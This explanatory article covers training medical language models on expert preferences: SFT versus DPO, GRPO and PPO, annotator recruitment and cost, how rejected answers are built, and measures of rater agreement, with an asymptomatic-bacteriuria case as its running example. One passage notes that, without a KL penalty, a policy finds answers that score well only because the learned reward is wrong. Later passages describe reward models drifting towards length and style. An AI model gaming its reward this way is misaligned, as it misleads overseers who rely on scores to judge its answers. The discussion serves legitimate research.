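# Training specialised AI models on expert preferences in medicine and other high-stakes fields

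## What preference training adds to a fine-tuned model

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first pre-train it on a very large collection of text, which gives a base model, and then post-train the base model to answer questions. Preference training is a part of post-training. It uses judgements about which of several answers to the same question is better, and adjusts the model to make answers of the better kind more likely. For a model meant for medicine, law or finance, practitioners of the field are best placed to make those judgements.

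Preference training usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. SFT is simpler and cheaper, so a developer with many answers written by doctors might reasonably ask why the model needs anything more.

### How a model assigns probability to an answer

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out:

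P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

If the model gives "No" a probability of 0.4 as the first token and "antibiotics" a probability of 0.5 after that, the probability that its answer starts with those two tokens is 0.2 (the figures are invented). Every answer the model could write has some probability, including bad ones, and all the training described here shifts probability from some answers to others.

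An 84-year-old nursing home resident feels well and has no fever, urgency or pain on passing urine, but a routine urine culture has grown bacteria. Doctors who look after nursing homes often have to decide whether to give antibiotics in such cases. The condition, asymptomatic bacteriuria, affects up to half of the women in long-term care. *Indiscriminate antibiotic prescribing for nonspecific symptoms perpetuates gender-based healthcare inequities* explains that the Infectious Diseases Society of America and the American Geriatrics Society advise against treating it in people who are not pregnant and have no urinary symptoms. *Implementation of pharmacist-led intervention on asymptomatic bacteriuria treatment in adults patients* (Urreta, Landayan and colleagues, 2026) adds two further exceptions, certain urological procedures and the first month after a kidney transplant. It also reports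 that up to 75% of patients with the condition receive antibiotics they do not need. Recommending antibiotics for this resident would therefore be wrong, but it sounds right and matches a good deal of real practice, so text drawn from medical records quite likely contains many such recommendations.

### What imitation leaves out

For SFT, a developer collects prompts and pairs each with a good answer. Training raises the probability of each token in that answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, describe this as training the model to mimic reference answers. The training loss includes only the answers in the dataset. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the method therefore disregards every other plausible response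 to the prompt.

SFT makes the example answer more likely. Since probabilities add up to one, other responses must become less likely overall, but SFT does not specify which ones. They may be gibberish or off-topic replies. A wrong answer that shares the example's vocabulary and tone may even become more likely too.

Fine-tuning a model only on preferred answers can also make rejected answers more probable. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a model with 350 million parameters, on the preferred answers from a public dataset of dialogues in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected answer. The probabilities of both kinds of answer rose together, and some rejected answers ended up more probable than the preferred ones. A small model trained on general chat is weak evidence about the size of the effect in a current medical model. But the cause is the supervised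 fine-tuning (SFT) objective, which has no term for rejected answers, whatever the model's size.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can discourage some wrong answers even though it only imitates example answers, because making one token more likely at a given position makes the others less likely. If an SFT set has many bacteriuria cases whose answers all open with "No", the model becomes less likely to open with "Yes" in such cases. This works well enough when one or two tokens contain the whole error, but much less well when the fault is spread over an answer, for example when it omits an exception or a warning the doctor would have given, or adds a precautionary prescription after three sound paragraphs.

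Preference training adds a comparison between better and worse responses, which SFT lacks. According to Lambert, SFT updates the model token by token towards one specific response, whereas preference training adjusts it at the level of the whole response and includes examples of what to avoid. He says preference training largely changes style, with a smaller gain in capability. In medicine, style overlaps with clinical content, since whether an answer states its exceptions or admits doubt is partly a matter of each. Still, comparing two answers can make a model favour one over the other, but it is a poor way to teach a drug interaction that was absent from the model's earlier training data.

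### One question through the whole pipeline

Before fine-tuning, the base model may not answer the question about the nursing-home resident at all. It continues text, and a plausible continuation of an exam-style question is another exam-style question.

After SFT on a few thousand clinical questions with doctors' answers, the model replies in the right form. One sampled answer might advise against antibiotics, explain that bacteria that cause no symptoms seldom do harm, and list the symptoms that should prompt a call to the doctor. Another might give the same explanation almost word for word and then recommend a five-day course of antibiotics as a precaution.

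A geriatrician reads both answers and marks the first as better. The prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer make up one *preference pair*. A training set contains hundreds or thousands of these pairs.

Preference training then changes the model, and four terms describe how. The *policy* is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The *reward* is the number that training tries to raise, here a score that is higher for the first answer than for the second. The *reference model* is a frozen copy of the model, usually the SFT version, kept for comparison. In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, for instance, the model fine-tuned on experts' diagnostic reasoning serves as the reference for all the later stages. The *KL penalty* (for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability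 distributions are) is a cost that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from the reference model's. Training looks for the policy with the highest value of:

average reward − β × (distance from the reference model)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual estimate of the penalty for one token as β times the difference between the logarithms of its probability under the policy and under the reference model. If a token's probability is 0.2 under the reference model and 0.4 under the policy, the difference is about 0.69, and with β at 0.1 the penalty reduces the reward by about 0.07.

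Developers accept this drawback of the penalty because a learned reward only estimates what the geriatrician would say. Without the penalty, a policy will find answers that score well because the estimate is wrong. Some developers still drop it. *Baichuan-M2* (2025), the report on a Chinese medical model, gives two reasons: the penalty limits the growth of the reward, and running the reference model takes computing power.

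The last step is to test the model on questions that played no part in training. Savage and colleagues, for example, divided each dataset into four parts, for training, monitoring the training, choosing among candidate models and final testing. They started preference training from the best SFT model, then compared the base, SFT and preference-trained models on the same test questions. Including the SFT model let them measure what preference training had added. For the bacteriuria example, a sensible test would also include a pregnant woman with the same culture result, because a model that had only learned "never treat" would be right about the nursing-home resident but wrong about her.

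### Where the signal comes from

The reward has to come from somewhere, and accounts of medical models often run together sources that carry quite different information.

One source is an expert's comparison of answers, as in the geriatrician's choice above. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used such comparisons to train *Zhongjing*, an early Chinese medical model. Six annotators, all medical postgraduates or practising physicians, ranked 20,000 of the model's outputs using criteria that put safety ahead of professionalism and fluency. The team then trained a reward model, a second network that outputs a score, to reproduce the rankings. A comparison can capture things nobody has written down, but it only shows which answer is better, not whether any is correct. Yang and colleagues found that for some questions all four answers the model generated could contain errors, so that even the best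 was wrong. They rewrote such answers by hand as admissions of ignorance.

Unlike expert preferences, an answer key covers only the conclusion. The key for the nursing-home question is "no antibiotics", so any answer that reaches that conclusion earns the full reward, whether or not it mentions the warning symptoms. *MedAction* (2026) trains a diagnostic model with this kind of reward, based on whether the final diagnosis is right, and adds a second reward for ordering tests that do not lead the working diagnosis astray. Experts may well have written the key, but it records a fact about the case, not which of two correct answers a clinician would prefer.

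Experts can also write a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for judging an answer to a particular prompt. For the resident, it might give points for withholding antibiotics and for naming the symptoms to watch, and deduct them for a precautionary course. A *grading model*, usually another language model, checks which criteria an answer meets. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) uses many such criteria in place of a single preference signal, and checks factual claims separately against medical sources because one overall score may reward fluent but made-up claims. A rubric reflects professional judgement, but the experts write it in advance and never see the answers that the grading model scores.

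In *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, Tanna and Jindal (2026) argue that neither human preferences nor right-or-wrong checking suits clinical question answering. Part of their reward uses a standard medical vocabulary to measure how far the medical concepts in an answer overlap with those in a reference answer.

The name of a training algorithm does not show whether a model was trained on expert preferences or for correctness. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), for example, samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average, and it works with any kind of score. It is preference training only when the score reflects expert judgement, through either a reward model fitted to experts' choices or a rubric that experts wrote. If the score comes from an answer key, GRPO trains the model for correctness. *Baichuan-M2* used GRPO in both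 ways, first with rule-based rewards and then with rubrics.

The same caution applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Each pair needs a preferred and a rejected answer, but an expert need not have compared them. For board-exam questions, Savage and colleagues used the correct option as the preferred answer and a randomly chosen wrong option as the rejected one. For summaries of hospital notes, they used GPT-4's version as preferred and one from the weaker Llama 2 as rejected. The term "human feedback" can also be used loosely. *Decoding large language models for radiology* (Vahdati, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2025) gives as its radiology example of human feedback a chest X-ray system that used a language model as the judge.

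### From video games to medical models

Lambert traces modern reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to work by Paul Christiano and colleagues in 2017, in which people compared short clips of a program playing Atari games and a reward model learned from their choices. Researchers applied the idea to language models in 2019. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard recipe in 2022. OpenAI started with SFT, then trained a reward model on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts, and then used reinforcement learning against that reward model. It used nearly the same procedure for the first ChatGPT.

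The InstructGPT results explain much of the enthusiasm for preference training. According to Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, labellers preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks with a supplied text, InstructGPT added information absent from that text 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. However, GPT-3 had gone through neither SFT nor preference training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of preference training. For the largest models, reinforcement learning took about twelve times as much computing as SFT, but under 2% of what GPT-3's pre-training had taken. Those figures exclude the cost of the labellers, who in medicine are doctors.

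DPO appeared in May 2023 and removed both the reward model and the reinforcement learning loop. GRPO followed in 2024. It kept reinforcement learning but dropped the critic, an extra network that the older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs to estimate how good an answer is likely to be. *WildTrace* (2026) attributes GRPO's efficiency gain to this change. Medical developers adopted each method fairly quickly. Zhongjing, which used a reward model and PPO, dates from August 2023. *The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs* calls RLHF expensive and often unstable, and uses DPO instead.

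Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, surveyed the field and sorted its models by training method. Their account of the stage after SFT gives this picture:

| Method | Medical models |
|---|---|
| PPO with a reward model | HuatuoGPT-o1, ClinicalGPT-R1, DDO |
| GRPO | Lingshu, Baichuan-M2, BioMed-R1, EHR-R1, MedResearcher-R1 |
| Reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards on multiple-choice questions | AlphaMed |
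| DPO | MedFound, MedS3, UltraMedical |
| Contrastive and simple preference optimisation, two methods related to DPO | Citrus |

The table shows how widely these algorithms are used, but less about how often doctors' preferences have shaped a medical model. Of the three DPO models, Ren and colleagues describe only MedFound as aligned with expert preferences. MedS3 used DPO to refine chains of reasoning that a search procedure had generated, and UltraMedical used it to improve clinical reasoning over repeated rounds.

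## Collecting judgements from experts

Before training a model on doctors' preferences, a team has to decide who judges, which cases the judges see, what they do with each case, where the worse answer in each pair comes from, and how many pairs to pay for. The training program receives nothing from the experts except these pairs, so a careless choice directly affects what the model learns.

### Who judges

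Ordinary users are the cheapest judges. Chatbot Arena, a public website where people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better reply, has released large sets of votes, some of them on medical questions. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked how well such votes match doctors' preferences. The team pooled three Chatbot Arena releases with HelpSteer3-Preference, a public dataset of human comparisons, to get 103,575 questions, each with a pair of answers. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to select the 7,034 questions (about 7%) that needed clinical or biomedical knowledge, and three physicians independently relabelled each pair.

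The physicians' choices matched the lay users' original labels only 60 to 64% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The physicians also disagreed with one another. All three chose the same answer for 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, so two of them picked at random agreed about 70% of the time (0.552 + 0.448 × 1/3). A lay user's label was therefore six to ten percentage points worse than another physician's label at predicting a physician's choice. That difference is enough to justify paying doctors, but it is much smaller than the 60 to 64% figure alone suggests. Lyu and colleagues took the majority of the three votes as the clinicians' preference.

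Physicians who judge a model's answers can differ widely in experience. For *SafeMed-R1* (2026), a medical model with an emphasis on safety and ethics, the developers recruited 160 physicians in 14 specialties over two months. One in ten was a chief medical officer. The rest were residents still in specialist training, 47% in their first or second year and 43% in their third year or later. They first marked question-and-answer pairs as usable or not, based on whether the answer was relevant, factually correct and sufficient for a clinical setting. A second-year resident can probably do that well, but a geriatrician's years in nursing homes should count for more when the question is whether to leave a frail 84-year-old without antibiotics.

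Some teams use very few judges. In *DongYuan*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built a model for digestive disorders that combines Chinese and Western medicine. Two physicians trained in both traditions annotated the data without seeing each other's work, and a senior chief physician settled their disagreements. Savage and colleagues relied on one physician, who was also an author, for a task in which a model sorts patients' messages by urgency. Small panels give consistent labels, but the model learns one or two people's idea of what is urgent, and the data doesn't show where other doctors would differ.

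### Which cases the experts see

That physician graded 2,400 messages from Stanford's clinics. The team then removed those that were ambiguous or needed no response, which left 1,800. Such filtering is a common way to get clean data, but a triage system in a real clinic also receives ambiguous messages, and a doctor's judgements on those would have been the most useful for training it.

Other developers instead save their experts for difficult cases. *MedXIAOHE* (2026), the report on ByteDance's medical model for images and text, describes a filter based on disagreement. Several independent models answer the same question about the same image, and software measures how consistent their answers are. If the answers differ substantially, or if the key medical findings remain uncertain, the case goes to medically trained annotators. They see the competing answers and the evidence for a consensus,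 check the facts and rank the answers.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a similar filter in *MentalHospital* to train models that grade psychiatric consultations. They ran 20 language models three times each on 200 cases and split the consultations into stages, such as the interview and the diagnosis. Five other models then assessed each stage and scored it from 1 to 5. Where enough of the five gave the same score, their assessments became examples for SFT. Otherwise, a clinician read the five assessments and picked the one whose score and reasoning best fitted the consultation. Every assessment with the same score as the clinician's pick counted as preferred, and the others as rejected. If two of the five had that score, a single choice gave six preference pairs. This method needs little of the clinician's time, but it also marks as preferred some reasoning that the clinician did not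 pick.

Filters of this kind rely on models disagreeing when a case is hard and agreeing only when they are right. But models that learned from similar text can agree on a mistake, and then no expert sees the case. Asymptomatic bacteriuria is a likely example, because many patients receive antibiotics for it against the guidelines. Yang and colleagues' results give some reason to worry, because the general-purpose language model they tested as a judge gave the same score as the specialists only 22.5% of the time. An inexpensive safeguard is to send the experts a random sample of the cases on which the models agree and count how often the agreed answer is wrong.

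### What the experts do with each case

Choosing between two answers is the quickest task. Ranking four answers takes longer but yields six pairwise comparisons. Neither method records the expert's reasons. If the geriatrician prefers the answer without antibiotics, the label does not show whether the other answer lost because it prescribed them or because its list of warning symptoms was too short. *ProMedical* (2026), which introduces a medical dataset of 50,000 examples, criticises existing preference data in general because coarse comparisons lack detail at the level of individual rules.

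One partial remedy is to rank the criteria in advance. Li and colleagues' physicians put safety first and outright rejected any answer with a contraindicated treatment, an obvious misdiagnosis or another clinical risk. They then checked whether the answer connected test results to the reasoning of Chinese medicine, and finally whether its plan was specific enough to carry out.

Doctors can also correct a model's draft answer. The draft then becomes the rejected answer and the corrected version becomes the preferred one, so the two differ only where the doctor thought a change was needed. A hospital that already uses AI drafts gets these corrections as a by-product of ordinary work.

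Doctors' edits are difficult to use as training data because doctors edit for many reasons. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), on AI-drafted summaries of hospital stays, separates "global" edits, which most clinicians would make given the same draft and records, from "personal" ones, which reflect an individual's style or preferred level of detail. Adding a specialist's consultation that the draft left out is presumably a global edit. Clinicians also differ in how much they edit. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) groups 207 clinicians by how they changed notes that software had drafted from their consultations. Most were moderate editors, who removed about 17 lay terms on average. A group of 28 removed about 133, probably because they restructured whole drafts, and four clinicians changed nothing. A developer who trained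 a model on all of this would give the heavy editors' habits a great deal of weight, and would count an untouched draft as good even if the doctor had barely looked at it.

Some corrections are right only in one place. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors in India revised model-written answers to patients' questions. They changed prices from dollars to rupees, replaced one type of operation with the type more common locally, and added advice to avoid sunlight and dust. These edits suit those patients, but a model for another country should not learn them. The doctors also found it hard to fit new sentences into the draft's polished prose, so their additions may stand out from the rest of the answer.

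### Rubric editing, and what a minute of a doctor's time buys

Lyu and colleagues asked their physicians to review rubrics as well as choose between two answers. For each pair, GPT-5.1 received the question, both answers and the physicians' majority preference, and drafted a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. One physician reviewed the draft, flagged wrong criteria, clarified vague ones and identified missing checks that were clinically relevant. A second physician then audited the proposed changes and the updated rubric. If the two disagreed, the rubric went through another round. Of the 7,034 rubrics, 5,297 needed one round, 1,083 needed two and 654 needed three, an average of 1.34. GPT-5.1 then put the approved text into a standard format.

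The group consisted of 111 physicians, including attending and chief physicians. Surgery and internal medicine were the largest specialties. Labelling and review took 632.2 hours and cost $15,172.80 at $24 an hour, or about 5.4 minutes and $2.16 per example.

Those 5.4 minutes include the work of several people. Each example needed three labels, for a total of 21,102, and each round of rubric review needed two physicians, which added 18,850 tasks. The average time across these roughly 40,000 labels and review tasks was about 57 seconds.

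A physician has an average of a minute to read a question and two answers and choose between them, or to read a question and up to 20 criteria and make corrections. At 240 words a minute, reading two answers of 200 words each takes more than a minute and a half. Some pairs were no doubt short, or had one clearly better answer, which would have left more time for the others. A minute is enough to notice that an answer advises someone with chest pain to go to bed, but not to look up a dose or check a guideline. Having three doctors review each pair helps with slips of attention, but much less with errors that none of them had time to find. The draft criteria may also have influenced the reviewers, because it is easier to spot a wrong criterion on a list than to think of a missing one.

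"Physician-verified" here describes a quick professional reaction rather than a case review, though that doesn't make the data bad. Spending five minutes on each piece of work would have taken about 3,300 hours and cost about $80,000, which is modest compared with the cost of developing a large model.

### Where the rejected answer comes from

In ClinAlign, both answers in a pair came from models that users had happened to compare. Many developers instead start with a good answer and then find or make a worse one. The table shows four ways to do this for the nursing-home resident with bacteria in her urine. The preferred answer advises against antibiotics and lists the symptoms that should prompt a call to the doctor. The rejected answers are all invented.

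| Source of the rejected answer | What it might say | What the pair can teach |
|---|---|---|
| A random wrong option from an exam question | "Order a CT scan of the abdomen" | To avoid an answer the model would seldom have given |
| A weaker model | A short, clumsy reply that bacteria always mean infection | The clinical point, mixed up with length and style |
| The model's own error | The right explanation, followed by a five-day course of antibiotics "to be safe" | To stop making a mistake it does make |
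| A good answer with a deliberate flaw | The preferred answer word for word, but without fever among the warning symptoms | The one detail that differs |

#### Random wrong options

In preference training, a model can use any feature that distinguishes the preferred answer from the rejected one. If the rejected answer is absurd, a crude feature is enough, and the model doesn't have to learn the finer distinction that a doctor cares about. Making an absurd answer less likely also changes little if the model rarely gave it.

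The experimental evidence for this is suggestive but mixed. Tanna and Jindal ran DPO on questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions, with a randomly chosen wrong option as the rejected answer. For two of their three models, fewer answers exactly matched the key after DPO than after SFT (60% against 68% for Phi-3-mini, and 63% against 77.5% for Qwen2.5-7B). For Llama-3.2-3B, the weakest of the three to begin with, more answers matched after DPO (64% against 57%). They conclude that a random wrong answer helps only a model that is still uncertain.

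Savage and colleagues built their pairs from MedQA in the same way, and DPO improved on SFT for both of their models. After SFT, those models answered at most about a third of the questions correctly, so the result fits the same explanation. However, Savage and colleagues tried several training settings and kept the best, while Tanna and Jindal report one setting and a single run of DPO per model. Tanna and Jindal also did not try harder wrong answers for comparison, so their training settings may explain their result as much as their data does.

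#### A weaker model's output

Using a strong model's answers as preferred and a weak model's as rejected is cheap and needs no annotators. The weak answers also contain the kinds of faults that models actually make. However, the strong model's length, layout and tone appear in every pair, while the clinical faults vary, so a model trained on these pairs can learn the style more easily than the clinical differences.

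*WorldPM* (2025), a study of models that predict human preferences, reports that the models' predictions followed style more closely than the human choices did. During training, the models quickly learned the pairs in which people had chosen the longer answer, but only gradually learned those in which people had chosen the shorter one. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) shows a similar effect in a model trained against a reward model. The reward model was built on English data that lean towards longer answers, and the model trained against it came to write much longer answers than any in those data.

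This casts doubt on Savage and colleagues' results for summaries, because GPT-4 both wrote the preferred versions and graded the trained models. The models may have scored higher partly because their summaries became more like GPT-4's.

It helps if the preferred and rejected answers in each pair are similar in length. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), which is about extracting information from pairs of narratives, took its rejected answers from a small Llama model and excluded outputs that differed greatly in size from the correct answer. Where the small model gave nothing suitable, the researchers made a minimal change to the correct answer and used that as the rejected one. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), Franzone, Noël and colleagues found that balancing the lengths of preferred and rejected answers substantially improved their legal models.

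#### The model's own errors

A model's own mistakes are ones it is liable to make, and they are written in its own style. *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding* (2026) describes a simple way to collect them. After SFT, the model writes short programs to calculate medical scores and doses. The researchers had it attempt its training questions again at eleven temperature settings, which control how randomly it chooses tokens. They ran every program and paired those that failed or gave a wrong result with correct versions. The two often differed by a single coefficient or variable.

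*UltraReporter for transforming spoken diagnostic cues into structured ultrasound reports* applies the same idea to text. A doctor dictates "gallbladder enlarged", then "gallstones", then "size 8.6 x 4.6". Doctors know from the numbers that the measurement belongs to the gallbladder, but a fine-tuned model may attach it to the stones. An automatic evaluator scores the model's reports. Reports that score poorly on accuracy or completeness become the rejected answers, and the reference report becomes the preferred one.

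Errors collected from another model may not match the ones the trained model makes. A survey, *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), warns that training on a fixed set of curated answers may not fix failures that arise only when a model continues its own text. A mathematics experiment hints at this problem. In *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models with DPO on correct and incorrect solutions from a larger model, and this beat SFT by only 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points on average. They did not run DPO on the small models' own errors, so the experiment doesn't show whether those would have worked better.

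The drawback of using a model's own errors is that somebody has to find them. Checking whether a program gives the right number reveals its errors, but advice about a frail patient has no such check. Experts have to find those errors, which takes up the time that the method was supposed to save.

#### Good answers with deliberate flaws

A developer can also damage a good answer on purpose. *Mind the Rarities* (2026), a study of rare skin diseases, started with 5,583 chains of diagnostic reasoning drawn from case reports. A model then wrote two kinds of bad version. One argued for a wrong diagnosis that a medical trainee might find plausible. The other kept the right diagnosis but put three or four logical errors into the reasoning. Both had to match the original in length, so that length would not reveal which version was better. This produced 10,308 pairs.

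Li and colleagues took good answers from their own SFT model, had experts verify them, and then had experts introduce typical errors, such as a leap in logic or the omission of key evidence. Each of their 12,800 pairs contains a verified answer and its altered version, so the two share a source, a style and most of their wording. However, the introduced errors may not be ones the model would have made.

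*Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence that preference pairs work better when they target specific clinical errors. With ordinary pairs, DPO on models that read medical images was often no better than a comparable amount of extra SFT. DPO with pairs built around particular types of clinical error did better than SFT and every other version of DPO in all the categories tested. The researchers present this as a proof of concept.

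When a model inserts the flaws, a professional needs to check them, because a faulty edit can leave a correct answer labelled as rejected. In *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026), a language model created the rejected reports by editing statements about a given condition, without seeing the X-ray. A radiologist then audited 70 pairs with the images at hand, 35 on fluid around the lungs and 35 on an enlarged heart, checking among other things whether the model had made the edit correctly. The sample was deliberately weighted towards pairs whose original data had no label for the condition, because these were the most doubtful and made up 64% of the training set. Seventy pairs is a small sample, but a day or so of a radiologist's time spent this way can reveal a fault repeated across thousands of examples.

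#### How much the rejected answer matters

Researchers disagree on how close the two answers should be. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) notes that some methods make the gap in quality as wide as possible while others keep the difference minimal. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that the quality of the preferred answers matters most and that the quality of the rejected answers matters less. It attributes the success of pairs with a strong contrast largely to their better preferred answers.

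That result comes from general tasks, where a better answer is usually better in every respect. In medicine, a common failure is a fluent answer with one dangerous sentence, and the most direct way to show this to a model is with a rejected answer that closely resembles the preferred one. Even so, the result's order of priorities seems right. Experts with limited time should probably first make sure that the preferred answers are correct, and only then make the rejected ones subtly different. Zhongjing's annotators found questions for which every available answer contained errors, a problem that no choice of rejected answer could solve.

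### How many examples

There is no agreed minimum number of training examples. Savage and colleagues trained models with 300 examples for recognising urinary infections, 1,300 for sorting messages, and more than 4,000 each for exam questions and summaries. Li and colleagues used 12,800 pairs for one group of disorders.

Counts of pairs can mislead, because one case can produce many of them. The 10,308 pairs on skin diseases came from 5,583 good answers, and a clinician's single choice in MentalHospital could yield six pairs. The number of different questions is a better guide. Lyu and colleagues trained a small model on sets of 1,000 to 20,000 questions, using the same total computing for each, so the model repeated the smaller sets more often. Its score on difficult health questions rose with every increase in the number of questions, with the largest gains between 1,000 and 5,000. They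 suggest that more questions cover more kinds of patient and more ways to go wrong. They trained on rubrics rather than pairs, but the same reasoning should apply to pairs.

A fixed budget therefore forces a choice between labelling more questions and collecting more labels per question. The ClinAlign physicians gave 21,102 labels, which could have covered three times as many questions with one label each. That would have added variety, but the team would have had no way to tell which labels another doctor would dispute.

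### Patient records and annotators' details

Experts judge best when they see the whole case, which is usually confidential. Lyu and colleagues used questions from public chat datasets instead of hospital records. Savage and colleagues removed identifying details from the Stanford messages and worked on a cloud system that complied with HIPAA, the US health privacy law. They published their other datasets and models, but not the messages or the models trained on them. A model can reproduce parts of its training data, so its weights may need the same protection as the records.

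Psychiatric histories are even harder to de-identify, because a life story can reveal who someone is without a name. For *MentalHospital*, Yang and colleagues de-identified 1,193 records inside the hospitals, using a locally installed language model, rule-based detectors and expert review. They masked or generalised exact dates, places and institutions, and replaced sensitive events with similar ones that could not identify the patient. The ethics boards of all participating centres approved the work, and patients did not have to give individual consent because the records had already been de-identified.

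De-identification can remove facts that a judge needs. For example, the first month after a kidney transplant is one of the exceptions to the rule against treating bacteriuria without symptoms. If de-identification has blurred the dates, a doctor may not know whether the transplant was three weeks or three months ago, and therefore which answer is better. Replacing dates with intervals, such as "day 20 after transplant", keeps this information.

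The annotators have a claim to privacy too. For *The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs*, developers invited physicians from a Spanish mailing list of 13,000 to compare models' answers. They asked for at least five years of practice but stored no names, ages, specialties or years of experience, in keeping with European data protection law. This protects the doctors but makes it impossible to check whether, say, surgeons and family doctors preferred different answers. Publishing totals for the whole group, as the SafeMed-R1 developers did for seniority, tells readers something about the annotators' backgrounds without identifying anyone.

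A useful record of the data would list the judges' specialties, seniority, country and pay, and whether they judged cases from their own field. It would include the exact instructions and whatever else was on the screen, since a judge who can see the models' consensus may follow it. It would also include every individual vote alongside the majority, the model or person that wrote each answer, a comparison of the lengths of preferred and rejected answers, and the cases that the team left out. The record should also include the hours the judges worked. Lyu and colleagues published their hours and the number of review rounds, and outsiders needed both figures to work out that a typical judgement took about a minute.

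## When experts disagree

Doctors who judge the same pair of answers often vote differently, but training still requires a single label. A dissenting vote may come from a doctor who misread an answer or from one with a different idea of good care, and the two look the same in the data. A developer therefore has to find out how much the experts disagree, and why, before deciding how to combine their votes.

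### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of cases on which two raters give the same verdict. It can be high for an uninteresting reason. Two doctors who each accept 95% of a model's answers will agree on about 90% of them even if they accept and reject at random. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) had three language models sort grading criteria into types. The models agreed 80% of the time, against 65% expected by chance, so Fleiss' kappa, the version for more than two raters, was (0.80 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or 0.43.

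Kappa can be near zero even when raters nearly always agree. In these invented figures, two doctors each judge two sets of 100 answers:

| | Nearly all answers good | Half of the answers bad |
|---|---|---|
| Both doctors accept | 90 | 45 |
| Only doctor A accepts | 5 | 5 |
| Only doctor B accepts | 5 | 5 |
| Both doctors reject | 0 | 45 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 90.5% | 50% |
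| Kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |

Suppose nearly all of 100 answers are good, and two doctors each accept 95 but never reject the same one. They agree on 90% of the answers, slightly less than the 90.5% expected by chance (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905), so nothing in the data suggests that they recognise the same faults. Asking doctors to choose between two answers largely avoids this problem if the order is random, because each position then wins about half the time.

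For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC). The version that matters here is:

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between raters + remaining variance)

The ICC falls when some raters are stricter than others. It also falls when the answers are about equally good, because there is little variance between them to detect.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works for any number of raters, even when some scores are missing. The expected disagreement comes from pairing scores at random, regardless of who gave them or for which answer, so alpha is negative when scores for the same answer differ more than randomly paired scores do. This can happen just because some raters are consistently stricter than others. If three doctors gave every answer a 4, a 4 and a 2, alpha would be about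 −0.5, even though they never disagreed about which answer was better.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Mental health is a hard test of agreement because no laboratory result shows whether a reply to a distressed person was good. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The replies answered invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. The psychiatrists practised with the scales for 90 minutes, then worked independently without knowing which model wrote each reply. Each of their 1,080 annotations contained eight scores from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

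The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and the usual guideline counts anything below 0.40 as poor. Four of the eight factors, with the three psychiatrists' average scores, show the pattern:

| Factor | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 |
| Severity of potential harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 |
| Empathy and validation | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 |
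| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 |

Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the pooled intraclass correlation (ICC) from 0.269 to 0.525, which counts as fair reliability. For the boundaries factor, where alpha was −0.203, the standard formula for averaging implies that a team would need about 16 psychiatrists to reach an ICC of 0.60, the threshold for good reliability.

In Jafari and colleagues' study, experts' scores varied slightly more for replies that might reinforce hallucinations than for those about suicide or self-harm. The mean absolute deviation was 0.602 points for hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. The paper nevertheless reports that disagreement was worst on suicide and self-harm, and seven of the ten most contested replies did concern these topics, where a wrong label could do the most damage.

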